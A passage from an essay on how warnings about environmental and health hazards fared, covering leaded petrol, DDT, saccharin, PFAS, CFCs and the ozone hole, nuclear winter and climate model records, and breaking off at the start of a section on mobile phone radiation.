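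The geochemist Clair Patterson found the flaw in Kehoe's comparison in 1965. His work on the age of the Earth had forced him to keep stray lead out of his samples, and he had noticed how much of it there was. He and his colleagues measured lead in old ice from Greenland, ancient bodies and fish from the deep Pacific, and estimated that modern people carried some 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Kehoe had been comparing people who had absorbed a lot of lead with villagers who had absorbed somewhat less. The villagers' levels were typical of the 20th century but not natural, so his comparison would hide any harm that both groups had suffered.

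Evidence that lead does harm at ordinary doses came in the 1970s, once the government paid for independent research. Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured lead in milk teeth from more than 2,000 children and found a loss of about five IQ points. The industry called this small, and no parent could notice it in one child, but across a population it can double the number of people with severe difficulties. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3 percent of people score below 70. If everybody loses five points, that share rises to about 4.8 percent, while the share above 130 falls from 2.3 to 1 percent.

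American regulators began to cut the lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits. The reduction tested Patterson's argument on a national scale. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent. Blood lead would not have fallen so far if most of the lead in people had been natural.

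The United States ended the use of leaded petrol in road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, wrote that it took two years to put lead into petrol and 60 to take it out. The American magazine The Nation estimated that 68 million young children in the United States had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987. This is a count of exposures above a threshold, so it can't be compared with the deaths from asbestos. Most of those children would never have known that they had been affected, roughly as Henderson had predicted.

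### Who had to prove what

At the 1925 conference, the doctors wanted industry to show that the additive was safe before the public used it. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation shifted the burden of proof to critics, calling the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asking whether America should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. From then on, critics had to prove that it harmed the public, which they could do only after people had absorbed the lead.

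Howard's argument had some merit, because knocking limited engine power and wasted fuel, and a rule that bans every unproven product would stop many harmless ones. But it depended on there being no good alternative, and Midgley had demonstrated one himself. In 1921 he drove a car on a blend with 30 percent alcohol and praised it to fellow engineers because it didn't knock, though he said alcohol from farm waste would have cost two dollars a gallon. By April 1925 he and his employer were telling the press that tetraethyl lead was the only material known to science that could do the job.

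Demanding proof is legitimate in science, but it becomes a campaign to manufacture doubt when the people demanding it also control or obstruct the research that could supply it. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) describes how, as leaded petrol grew more profitable, the industry financed scientists willing to support it. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop telling customers that leaded petrol was dangerous. By Patterson's account, men from Ethyl offered him research money for favourable results, and after he refused he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. Asbestos makers persuaded early researchers to write "tumour" when they meant cancer. The tobacco industry manufactured doubt most deliberately, and an executive at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in 1969.

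Some of these accounts call for caution because the people giving them were involved in the disputes. Needleman wrote about the lead industry's history but was also one of its targets, and Gee had advised a trade union on safety in asbestos plants. Needleman recalls a DuPont chemist telling him, after a good deal of wine, that the company would not spend $100 million on a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. The story may well be true, but it isn't strong evidence. The case against the lead industry rests more securely on the measured fall in blood lead. Industry-funded research also doesn't always favour the industry, since Turner Brothers commissioned the study in which Doll found the cancers.

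The European Environment Agency found that misplaced certainty that there was no harm had delayed action in most of the cases in its 2001 volume. The volume covers only cases of neglect, but the finding fits what happened with asbestos and lead, where the people who most confidently declared them safe had made few measurements or none.

### DDT and "Silent Spring"

A chemist first made DDT in 1873, but nobody knew it killed insects until the Swiss chemist Paul Müller showed it in 1939. It stopped a typhus epidemic in Naples in the winter of 1943–44, won Müller a Nobel Prize, and became the main weapon in a worldwide campaign against malaria. It also lasts for years, which at first seemed an advantage. In "Silent Spring" (1962), the biologist Rachel Carson argued that DDT and similar chemicals were killing wildlife and endangering people. The book opens with an imagined American town where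 the birds have fallen silent. Distillations' *Loud and Clear* credits Carson with combining scattered data into the first coherent account of what such chemicals do to the environment.

Carson was most clearly right about birds. DDT and its breakdown product DDE dissolve in fat and build up along the food chain. Macmillan's *I Want My DDT* explains how this happened in coastal waters. Small fish and crabs took up the chemicals, larger fish ate them, and eagles at the top took in the highest doses, somewhat as workers in a dusty factory do.

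Carson reported that birds were failing to breed, but she didn't know the main reason. In 1967 the British ornithologist Derek Ratcliffe compared eggs from old and recent collections and showed that the shells of peregrine falcons and sparrowhawks had become much thinner since the late 1940s, soon after DDT came into use. Experiments later confirmed that DDE, a breakdown product of DDT, thins the shells of some species, so the eggs break in the nest. *DDT*, by Bouwman, Bornman and colleagues, reports that white-tailed eagles on the Baltic coast stopped breeding normally while DDT was in use and began to recover after Sweden restricted it around 1970. Harm that appears with a chemical and recedes after its removal is about the strongest evidence that field observations can provide. Many countries restricted DDT within about ten years of Carson's book, so nobody can know how widely birds would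 otherwise have disappeared, as they do in its opening.

Her warning about cancer has been less clearly borne out. She urged people to remove carcinogens from food, water and air, and thought these chemicals would "most certainly" cause some birth defects. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) had long classed DDT as possibly carcinogenic. In June 2015 IARC (2015) convened 26 experts from 13 countries, who reclassified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". According to the Occupational Cancer Research Centre (2015), the evidence was sufficient in laboratory animals but limited in people, where studies had found associations with non-Hodgkin lymphoma and with testicular and liver cancer.

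IARC grades the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer (the hazard), not how many cancers it does cause (the risk), so the 2015 decision doesn't show that Carson's readers were in much danger. Bouwman and colleagues report the most alarming single result: among women who were 14 or younger when DDT came on the market in 1945, those with the most DDT in their blood were five times as likely to develop breast cancer as those with the least. Women who were older at first exposure showed no such link. The finding is plausible, since the young breast seems more vulnerable, but breast cancer isn't among the associations IARC based its 2015 grade on. More than 50 years after the book, the cancer claim has more support but isn't settled.

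### Did the restrictions kill people?

Carson's critics later charged that she caused millions of deaths from malaria by turning the world against DDT. In their view, the response to her warning did more harm than the chemical.

The dates don't fit the larger version of the charge. Mosquitoes were already showing resistance to DDT in 1951. The global campaign to eradicate malaria ended in 1969, in part because of that resistance. Most restrictions came in the following decade and applied mainly to farming. Several countries went on spraying DDT on house walls to kill mosquitoes, and the Stockholm Convention, the 2004 treaty that restricts long-lasting pollutants, permits this use until countries have affordable alternatives. In the 2000s the world still used more than 5,000 tonnes a year against insects that carry disease, most of it in India. Carson had not asked for a ban on all insecticides.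 She had warned that careless spraying would breed resistant insects, and less spraying of crops probably kept DDT useful against malaria for longer.

The charge does hold in one place. South Africa stopped using DDT against malaria in 1996 and switched to pyrethroid insecticides. A mosquito species resistant to pyrethroids but not to DDT then returned to the country, and serious outbreaks followed. The government went back to DDT and cases fell. Bouwman and colleagues call the situation unique to South Africa, but it shows that removing a dangerous chemical can lead to deaths where it was preventing disease. At about the same time, diplomats were considering a global ban with no exception for malaria, and the critics would have had a much better case if they had adopted it.

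The remaining risk falls on people who live in sprayed houses, who receive much higher doses of DDT than the general public. In one South African study, mothers in sprayed villages were 33 percent more likely to have a son with a defect of the urinary or genital organs. The researchers wanted further research before concluding that DDT was the cause. A family in a malarial district has to weigh this possible harm against a disease that is known to kill children.

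### Saccharin and the rat's bladder

The alarm about saccharin, an artificial sweetener, is one of the four that Hansen and Tickner accepted as regulatory false positives. In 1977 a Canadian study found more bladder tumours in male rats that ate a diet containing 5 percent saccharin. American law then forbade any food additive that caused cancer in animals, whatever the dose, so the Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban. Saccharin was the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market, and dieters and diabetics protested. Congress blocked the ban and required a label warning that saccharin had caused cancer in laboratory animals.

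Saccharin did give the rats tumours, and researchers eventually worked out how. Rat urine is concentrated and rich in protein and calcium phosphate, and when large doses of sodium saccharin change its composition, tiny solid particles form in it. The particles injure the lining of the bladder, and the surviving cells divide quickly to repair it. The extra divisions increase the chance of a cancerous mutation. Other sodium salts, including a form of vitamin C, have a similar effect in rats at comparable doses.

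The particles don't form in people, because human urine is more dilute and has far less protein, so nothing sets off the injury and the repair. Studies of people also suggested that saccharin doesn't cause bladder cancer in humans. The largest, by the National Cancer Institute, compared about 3,000 bladder cancer patients with nearly twice as many other people and found no overall increase in risk among users of artificial sweeteners. In 2000 the US government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens, and Congress removed the label.

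Tumours in rats can still be evidence of a risk to humans. Scientists cleared saccharin because they could identify the step that humans lack, and this took more than 20 years. In 1977 nobody could have known whether saccharin was one of the many chemicals that cause cancer in both rats and humans. The label was a modest measure while the question was open, and it cost much less than a ban would have.

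### PFAS: a warning that stayed in the files

PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals containing fluorine. They repel oil and water, and manufacturers have used them since the 1940s in products such as non-stick pans, stain-resistant carpets, food packaging and firefighting foam. The best known, PFOA and PFOS, hardly break down.

Much of the early evidence about PFAS was private. DuPont bought one of these chemicals, PFOA, from 3M and used it to make Teflon in West Virginia. Lawyers who later sued DuPont obtained internal papers showing that its toxicologists had found enlarged livers in rats by 1961 and advised extreme care in handling the chemical. In the 1970s the companies found PFAS in their workers' blood. In 1981, after 3M reported eye defects in the young of exposed rats, DuPont looked at a handful of babies born to its own workers and found eye defects in two. The group was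 too small to prove a cause, but the finding was a reason to investigate further and to report it. By 1984 DuPont knew that PFOA had reached local drinking water.

The public learned most of this only after a farmer whose cattle were dying took DuPont to court in 1999, so a history that counts only public warnings would start this one about 40 years too late. In 2005 the company agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle government charges that it had withheld information about the risks. Plaintiffs' lawyers chose the most damaging papers, but a separate settlement with local residents paid for a panel of independent epidemiologists to study tens of thousands of people who had drunk the water. The panel found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

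IARC's *Volume 135* (2025) classes PFOA as carcinogenic to humans and PFOS as possibly so. IARC reached the first verdict although studies of cancer in people gave only limited evidence. The tumours in animals were clear, and there was strong evidence that PFOA had effects typical of carcinogens in exposed people, among them a weakened immune system and changes in how the body controls its genes. Saccharin failed on exactly this kind of evidence. IARC's current verdicts on the chemicals in this section show how much depends on it:

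| Chemical | Cancer in people | Cancer in laboratory animals | How it acts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA | Limited evidence | Sufficient evidence | Strong evidence in exposed people | Carcinogenic (Group 1) |
| DDT | Limited evidence | Sufficient evidence | Not needed for the verdict | Probably carcinogenic (Group 2A) |
| PFOS | Inadequate evidence | Limited evidence | Strong evidence in exposed people | Possibly carcinogenic (Group 2B) |
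| Saccharin | Inadequate evidence | Sufficient evidence | Acts in rats by a route that humans lack | Not classifiable (Group 3) |

Even governments that agree PFAS are hazardous have since disagreed about how much of them to allow. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency limited PFOA and PFOS in drinking water to 4 parts per trillion each. In May 2025 it said that it would keep those two limits but give water suppliers until 2031 to meet them, and that it planned to withdraw the limits on several other PFAS. The European Union restricted PFAS in firefighting foams in October 2025, and since January 2026 its member states have had to limit the sum of 20 PFAS in drinking water to 100 parts per trillion. A French ban on PFAS in cosmetics and most clothing took effect the same month. A much wider European ban, which five countries proposed in 2023, was still under scientific review at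 the start of 2026.

### What each kind of evidence can and cannot show

Injured workers can establish beyond reasonable doubt that a substance harms people, but they are poor evidence that it has become safe. Lung cancer from asbestos usually takes 20 to 25 years to appear and mesothelioma about 40, and by then employers have normally reduced the dust. They can always attribute the deaths to past conditions, as Murray did in 1906. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". At a conference in New York in 1964, researchers presented figures from Rochdale as a sign that the danger to life might be gone. At the same meeting, Irving Selikoff, who had studied insulation workers through trade union records, reported asbestosis in 339 of 392 men with at least 20 years' exposure.

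The workers themselves can be misled in the same way. When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s, people pointed to the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party, overlooking those who had died.

Wildlife can reveal harm from a chemical spread thinly over a whole continent, which a factory study cannot, but only if somebody is watching the right animals. PCBs, the industrial chemicals on Simon's list, went into production before DDT. They did their worst damage to seals, but only fishermen saw seals regularly, and they mostly regarded them as competitors for the catch. DDT harmed large birds of prey, which had admirers all over the world, so scientists recognised it as a pollutant much sooner after its introduction than they did PCBs. Harm to one species also may not carry over to another. DDE thins the eggshells of falcons and pelicans but has little effect on those of chickens,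 and a failed egg is not direct evidence about cancer in people.

Laboratory animals are the only one of these sources that can give a warning before any person has been hurt. But without human cases, the results have to be extrapolated from one species and dose to another, which can lead to false alarms or missed dangers. Saccharin caused tumours in the animals through a process that people don't share. The Bureau of Mines tests of 1924 found no harm from leaded petrol because they were too small and too short to detect slow poisoning. Test results also protect people only if they hear about them. DuPont had its result on rat livers in 1961, but the people who drank the water near its plant didn't learn of it until this century.

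## Ozone depletion and nuclear winter: warnings from physical theory

A calculation can reveal a danger earlier than a test on rats can, because nothing has to be harmed first. In 1974 two chemists in California worked out that the gases in spray cans would destroy part of the ozone layer, before anyone had observed any loss. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule (O₃) instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, between about 15 and 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage crops and cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

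### The airliner that never flew

The worry about ozone began with a supersonic airliner that the American government was paying Boeing to develop in the 1960s, and which would fly in the stratosphere. Paul Crutzen, a Dutch chemist, showed in 1970 that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone without being used up, so a small amount can destroy a great deal. Harold Johnston of the University of California, Berkeley, applied this to jet exhaust and estimated that the planned fleet could cut the ozone layer by about half, in *Reduction of Stratospheric Ozone by Nitrogen Oxide Catalysts from Supersonic Transport Exhaust* (1971).

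Congress stopped paying for the aircraft in March 1971, five months before Johnston's paper came out, mainly because of its cost and noise. The large fleet never flew, so nobody can check his forecast against what happened. His chemistry was sound, but estimates of the size and even the direction of the effect depended on laboratory values that chemists kept revising. After a new measurement of one reaction in 1977, some models showed supersonic exhaust adding a little ozone. After later revisions, they showed a loss again.

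The dispute led the Department of Transportation to study the stratosphere for three years, so by 1974 scientists had models of it and balloon instruments to measure it.

### How one chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had seemed unusually safe for industrial chemicals because they don't burn, poison people or react with much. In 1971, the British scientist James Lovelock took a detector he had designed on a voyage to Antarctica and found one of them, CFC-11, in the air all along the route. The total in the atmosphere roughly matched everything industry had released. He wrote that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard", which was true at ground level. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, set out to find where the gases ended up, since nothing at ground level destroyed them.

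Their answer, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974), was that CFCs drift upwards for years until they rise above most of the ozone. Ultraviolet light there is strong enough to break them, which releases a chlorine atom (Cl):

- CCl₃F + ultraviolet light → CCl₂F + Cl

The chlorine then takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and passes it to a loose oxygen atom:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
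- ClO + O → Cl + O₂
- Net result: O₃ + O → 2 O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again. The cycle also uses up a free oxygen atom that might have combined with an oxygen molecule to make ozone. It stops when the chlorine reacts with another molecule, usually methane, and becomes hydrogen chloride. Other reactions can free the chlorine again, but eventually the hydrogen chloride sinks into the lower atmosphere and rain washes it out. By then one chlorine atom may have destroyed tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

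Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, which meant that the damage would lag far behind the emissions. Suppose a gas lasts 100 years on average and industry releases the same amount every year. After ten years, the air holds only about 10 percent of the amount it will eventually hold. Waiting for a visible effect before acting therefore lets the gas build up, and once emissions stop, it disappears at only about 1 percent a year.

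### A decade of changing forecasts

Rowland and Molina soon put the eventual loss at 7 to 13 percent of the world's ozone if emissions stayed constant. The US National Academy of Sciences then reviewed the question four times in eight years:

| Year of report | Eventual loss at constant emissions | Main change in the chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7 percent (range 2 to 20) | Modellers added chlorine nitrate, a compound that ties up chlorine |
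| 1979 | 16.5 percent (range 5 to 28) | One reaction proved much faster than chemists had thought, which left more chlorine active |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 percent | New measurements of reactions that free chlorine from hydrogen chloride |
| 1984 | 2 to 4 percent | Further revisions of the same kind |

The reaction that caused the jump in 1979 had also reversed the forecast for supersonic aircraft. These revisions changed the estimate of how much chlorine was free to take part in the cycle at any moment, but they did not cast doubt on the cycle itself. A model with more than a hundred reactions is sensitive to errors in a few of them.

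CFC manufacturers objected that the danger was only a theory. They argued that volcanoes and sea spray put far more chlorine into the air than spray cans did, that some unknown process might remove CFCs in the lower atmosphere, and that nobody had measured any ozone loss. DuPont, the largest producer, told Congress in 1974 that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed a threat to health.

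Scientists could check two of these objections fairly quickly. Natural chlorine mostly arrives as compounds that dissolve in water, so rain removes nearly all of it before it reaches the stratosphere. Air samples collected by balloon in 1975 showed that CFCs thinned out with height much as Molina and Rowland had calculated. In 1976 the chemist James Anderson detected chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the stratosphere, which was strong evidence because it forms when chlorine attacks ozone.

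The third objection was true, but it was weak evidence against the theory, because the loss Rowland expected by the mid-1970s was under 1 percent, less than natural variation. Demanding a measured loss amounted to demanding a delay of ten years or more. Frank Howard's appeal for proof in 1925 had a similar effect in the debate over leaded petrol.

Some governments acted anyway. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, three years after the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations weather agency, issued its first global statement on the risk (WMO 2025). Then forecasts of ozone loss fell and so did public interest, while manufacturers went on using CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam.

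### The hole that no model had shown

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at Halley, on the Antarctic coast, since 1957. In *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica* (1985), Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that the October average had dropped from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone at ground level thinning from three millimetres to two. A year before the paper, the Academy had expected an eventual worldwide loss of 2 to 4 percent. American satellites had also recorded the low values, but NASA's software flagged anything under 180 units as suspect, and NASA scientists were still checking those readings when the British paper appeared.

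The models failed because they treated the stratosphere as a mixture of gases. In a gas, most chlorine sits harmlessly in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. Antarctica has something more, as the UN's Ozone Secretariat explains: a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps very cold air in winter, and clouds form in it. Susan Solomon and colleagues (1986), in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, proposed that the two harmless compounds react on the surface of the cloud particles:

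- HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

Chlorine gas (Cl₂) builds up in the dark, and the spring sunlight splits it into atoms. That still left a difficulty, since the original cycle needs loose oxygen atoms and there are few of them at that height under a low sun. Luisa and Mario Molina solved it in 1987 with a cycle in which chlorine monoxide reacts with itself:

- 2 (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂)
- ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂
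- Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂
- Net result: 2 O₃ → 3 O₂

Atmospheric scientists had at least two other serious explanations in 1986. One group thought the winds had changed and were lifting ozone-poor air from below. Another blamed nitrogen oxides produced during a peak of solar activity. The three theories predicted different air chemistry inside the hole, so scientists could test them with expeditions in 1986 and 1987. The solar theory predicted high levels of nitrogen oxides, but instruments found very little. The wind theory predicted air rich in gases from near the ground, but levels of these gases were lower than usual. When a NASA research plane flew into the vortex in September 1987, chlorine monoxide rose to hundreds of times its normal level just where ozone fell.

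The 1974 warning was therefore right that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, because they release chlorine, which destroys ozone in a repeating cycle. The gas reactions that Molina and Rowland described matter most in the upper stratosphere, and *State of the Climate in 2025* (2026) still lists chlorine from human sources as one of the two largest influences on ozone at about 42 kilometres. But nobody foresaw where the worst damage would happen, in which season, or how soon. Forecasts of the amount of ozone loss were also poor, and their stated ranges did not show how poor. The Academy's 1976 range of 2 to 20 percent allowed for errors in the reactions chemists knew about, but could not allow for a reaction they had left out. Average global losses reached about 3 to 5 percent in the 1990s, which was close to the figure forecast in 1984 but came many decades earlier than predicted.

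The error also made the danger look smaller than it was. Critics of environmental alarms often assume that models overstate the danger, and the Academy's 1979 estimate probably did. But the 1984 estimate was the most refined of the four and also the most reassuring, and by then a third of the spring ozone over Halley had already disappeared.

### The Montreal Protocol and the world it avoided

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which froze production of the main CFCs and then required countries to halve it by the end of the century. The delegates accepted the general theory and a forecast of future ozone loss, even though the best estimates of that loss at the time were small. The aircraft results were not yet published, and the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later stressed that the delegates had not relied on the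 ozone hole. In 1988, after an international panel reported that ozone was falling over the northern mid-latitudes too, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out, due by 1996 in rich countries.

The preface to the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume dates the first clear signal for action on CFCs to 1974. Counting from then, governments took 13 years to agree on worldwide controls, compared with 101 years from the first report on asbestos to the British ban. CFC controls came faster partly because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell the substitutes.

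Because people acted, researchers can only simulate what the gases would have done. *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) simulated a world in which emissions grew by 3 percent a year. Global ozone fell 17 percent below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67 percent below it by 2065, and sunburning radiation in the northern summer more than doubled. *Skin cancer risks avoided by the Montreal Protocol* (van Dijk et al., 2013) estimated that the treaty would prevent about two million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030.

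The chemistry in these simulations has passed many tests. Their weak point is the assumption that emissions would keep growing by 3 percent a year until 2065. That rate was modest by the standards of the 1960s, but it is hard to believe that governments would have let the growth continue that long while people got sunburned in minutes. The results for the early decades are therefore more credible than those for the later ones. Even so, the simulated loss of 17 percent by 2020 is far above the 1984 forecast, mainly because the Academy assumed constant emissions.

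### Recovery so far

The size of the ozone hole varies a good deal with the weather. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). Its maximum ozone deficit was 36.7 million tons, compared with an average maximum of 50.1 million tons for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, which NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes to an unusually powerful polar vortex. Its peak area was 10.5 million square miles, and it could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had been at their 2000 levels. When an earlier hole turned out small, the atmospheric chemist A. R. Ravishankara told Scientific American that "one year does not make a trend" (*The Ozone Hole Is Steadily Shrinking because of Global Efforts*). The same caution applies to a year with a large hole.

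A better test looks for the pattern that falling chlorine should produce. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, compared ozone changes by month and height with model results and concluded with 95 percent confidence that Antarctic ozone is recovering because of the cut in ozone-depleting chemicals. The international assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. A news report, The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), gives the 2070s for Antarctica. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The dates could slip partly because factories still use some CFCs as raw materials, and the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026)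 reports that more of these gases escape than scientists had expected.

The harm to people is harder to trace than the loss of ozone. *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando, mas seu buraco atingiu o pico* (2026), a Portuguese-language report of WMO's findings, puts average ozone over the northern mid-latitudes only 2 percent below its 1964 to 1980 level. But yearly doses of ultraviolet light in parts of Europe have risen by up to 20 percent since 1995, mostly because cloud cover has decreased. Skin cancer also depends on how much time people spend in the sun. Scientists might still be arguing about the warning if it had claimed only that skin cancer would rise.

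### Why the theory could be tested within a decade

Each step in Molina and Rowland's argument implied something that instruments could soon detect. If the theory was right, the stratosphere had to contain chlorine monoxide, and it had to contain CFCs in concentrations that fell with height. Balloon measurements confirmed both within about two years, long before anyone could detect a loss of ozone. The tests were cheap, and different results could have refuted the theory.

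It also helped that industry was already releasing CFCs, so scientists could test the prediction by measuring the atmosphere. They could compare new ozone measurements with old ones, because the record at Halley went back to 1957 and the one at Arosa, in Switzerland, to 1926. Nobody had started either record to study CFCs. Without the Halley record, it would have been much harder to show that low ozone in October was new.

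### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter has no such record, because the harm would follow only from a nuclear war. Crutzen and the chemist John Birks pointed out in 1982 that burning cities and forests would fill the sky with smoke. In *Nuclear Winter* (1983), Turco, Toon, Ackerman and colleagues, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated the effect on climate. Sagan announced the results to the public before the paper appeared. In their main scenarios, with several thousand megatons of explosions, soot blocked almost all sunlight and inland temperatures fell to between −15 and −25°C, even in summer. A companion paper by biologists said that human extinction could not be ruled out.

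The physics is simple in outline. Black soot absorbs sunlight, which warms the air high up and leaves the ground dark and cold. If the soot reaches the stratosphere, it is above the rain and can stay for years. The difficulty is in the quantities, because the amount of soot that gets there is a product of several uncertain numbers:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of fuel that burns × soot per kilogram of fuel × share lifted high enough

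If each of the five factors could be twice or half its best guess, their product could be up to 32 times too high or too low.

The 1983 model was also crude, representing the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, with no winds, seasons or oceans. Oceans hold a great deal of heat, and winds carry it inland. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found a summer cooling of very roughly 10 to 15°C. In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986) they judged the "global apocalyptic conclusions" highly improbable, though they still thought failed harvests could kill more people than the bombs. By 1990 Turco and his colleagues had lowered their estimate to an average summer cooling of 10 to 20°C over northern lands.

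A partial test came in 1991, when Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across southern Asia, but it didn't. It stayed below the stratosphere and mostly washed out within weeks, though temperatures beneath it fell by several degrees around the Persian Gulf. Sagan later admitted the mistake. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a sceptical essay on predictions of doom, counts this against the whole theory. The Kuwait fires are evidence against the claim that any large, sooty fire will push its smoke into the stratosphere. They're weaker evidence about a burning city, because separate wells spread over a desert don't combine their heat into one column of rising air the way the fires in Hamburg did in 1943.

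Palladium also cites the Canadian wildfires of 2017, whose smoke disappeared from the stratosphere sooner than nuclear winter models would imply, but the study of those fires gives a more mixed result. Yu, Toon, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere to form a persistent plume*, found that sunlight heated the soot and lifted the smoke from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months. Nuclear winter theory depends on this self-lifting, which nobody had seen so clearly before. However, the smoke lasted about 40 percent less time than the modellers had expected, apparently because ozone and sunlight broke down its organic part. Wildfire smoke is mostly organic, while smoke from burning cities would contain more pure soot, which lasts longer.

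Modellers today disagree mainly about how much soot would rise. *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen, Robock and colleagues, 2019) assumed 150 million tons of soot in a modern climate model and again found freezing summers over much of the Northern Hemisphere, with effects lasting years. Xia and colleagues (2022) fed such results into crop models and estimated that more than five billion people could starve. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo, Koo and colleagues, 2018) instead simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan. Nearly all the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and the effect on climate was small. Robock and others replied that the simulated district was a thinly built suburb with too little to burn. In 2020, a group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory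 found that either result could follow, depending on how much fuel a city holds.

Palladium dismisses the original models partly because the people who built them were activists who wanted to frighten world leaders. Sagan's politics may explain why he announced the results so early and so confidently, but they are not evidence about how high soot rises. The early model probably didn't justify the claim of −25°C in summer. We still don't know whether a large nuclear war would cause worldwide famine, but present evidence makes it too plausible to count the warning as a false alarm.

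### Have climate models been right?

Warnings about global warming also came from physical theory, and they included many forecasts for specific dates that people can check. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) collected 17 projections of average global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, within the margins of error.

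A projection can miss because the physics is wrong or because its makers misjudged how much carbon dioxide and other gases people would release. To separate the two, the researchers divided the warming in each projection by its change in forcing, the extra energy that the added gases trap, in watts per square metre. This ratio matched the observed one in 14 of the 17 projections. The best-known forecast, which James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988, showed about 50 percent too much warming in its middle scenario, but its ratio was close to the real one. Hansen had assumed more methane and more CFCs than the air now contains. CFC levels are lower than he assumed largely because of the Montreal Protocol.

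The oil industry's private forecasts did equally well. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) found that 63 to 83 percent of the projections ExxonMobil's scientists made from 1977 to 2003 were accurate. In public, the company stressed how uncertain climate models were.

This is a better record than the Academy had with ozone, but average temperature is easy to forecast because it depends mostly on the total energy the planet retains. The record also covers only forecasts made by models. Palladium mentions failed predictions of drowned coastal cities without naming a projection that contained them. Good average accuracy across models also doesn't guarantee that the next one will be accurate, and several of the newest models produce faster warming than the historical record supports.

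Sea level is harder to predict, because it depends on how ice sheets break up. Törnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era*, checked a forecast that the UN's climate panel made in the mid-1990s. Its middle estimate was a rise of about 8 centimetres over 30 years, and the sea rose by about 9. But the panel had expected the ice sheets to add very little, and they added about 2 centimetres more than that.

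## Mobile phone radiation: warnings from weak statistical associations

Chemists predicted the loss of ozone from theory before anyone had measured it. With mobile phones, there was little theoretical reason to expect harm, and the warning came from statistics about people with brain tumours. Phones communicate by radio waves, typically at a frequency of about 2 gigahertz. A photon at that frequency has only about a millionth of the energy needed to knock an electron out of a molecule, so radio waves, unlike X-rays, can't break DNA directly. They warm the tissue that absorbs them, but safety limits keep that warming within the body's normal variation. Radio waves could in principle cause cancer by some other route, as saccharin did in rats. But in *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk*, a 2024 review for the WHO, Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues knew of no established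 mechanism at exposures below the international limits.

Researchers have concentrated on tumours of the head, because people hold phones to their ears and the radiation weakens quickly with distance. They have mainly studied glioma, a tumour of the brain's supporting cells; meningioma, a mostly benign tumour of the membranes around the brain; and acoustic neuroma, a benign tumour on the nerve between the ear and the brain.

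### How a study of patients can mislead

These tumours are rare, so researchers who follow healthy people have to wait years for enough of them to fall ill. Most researchers have instead used a quicker design, the case-control study. They find people who already have a tumour (cases), choose similar people who don't (controls), and ask both groups how much they used a phone in the past. The result is an odds ratio, which is the odds of phone use among the cases divided by the odds among the controls. A ratio of 1 means no association, and for a rare disease a ratio of 1.4 means phone users have roughly a 40 percent higher risk.

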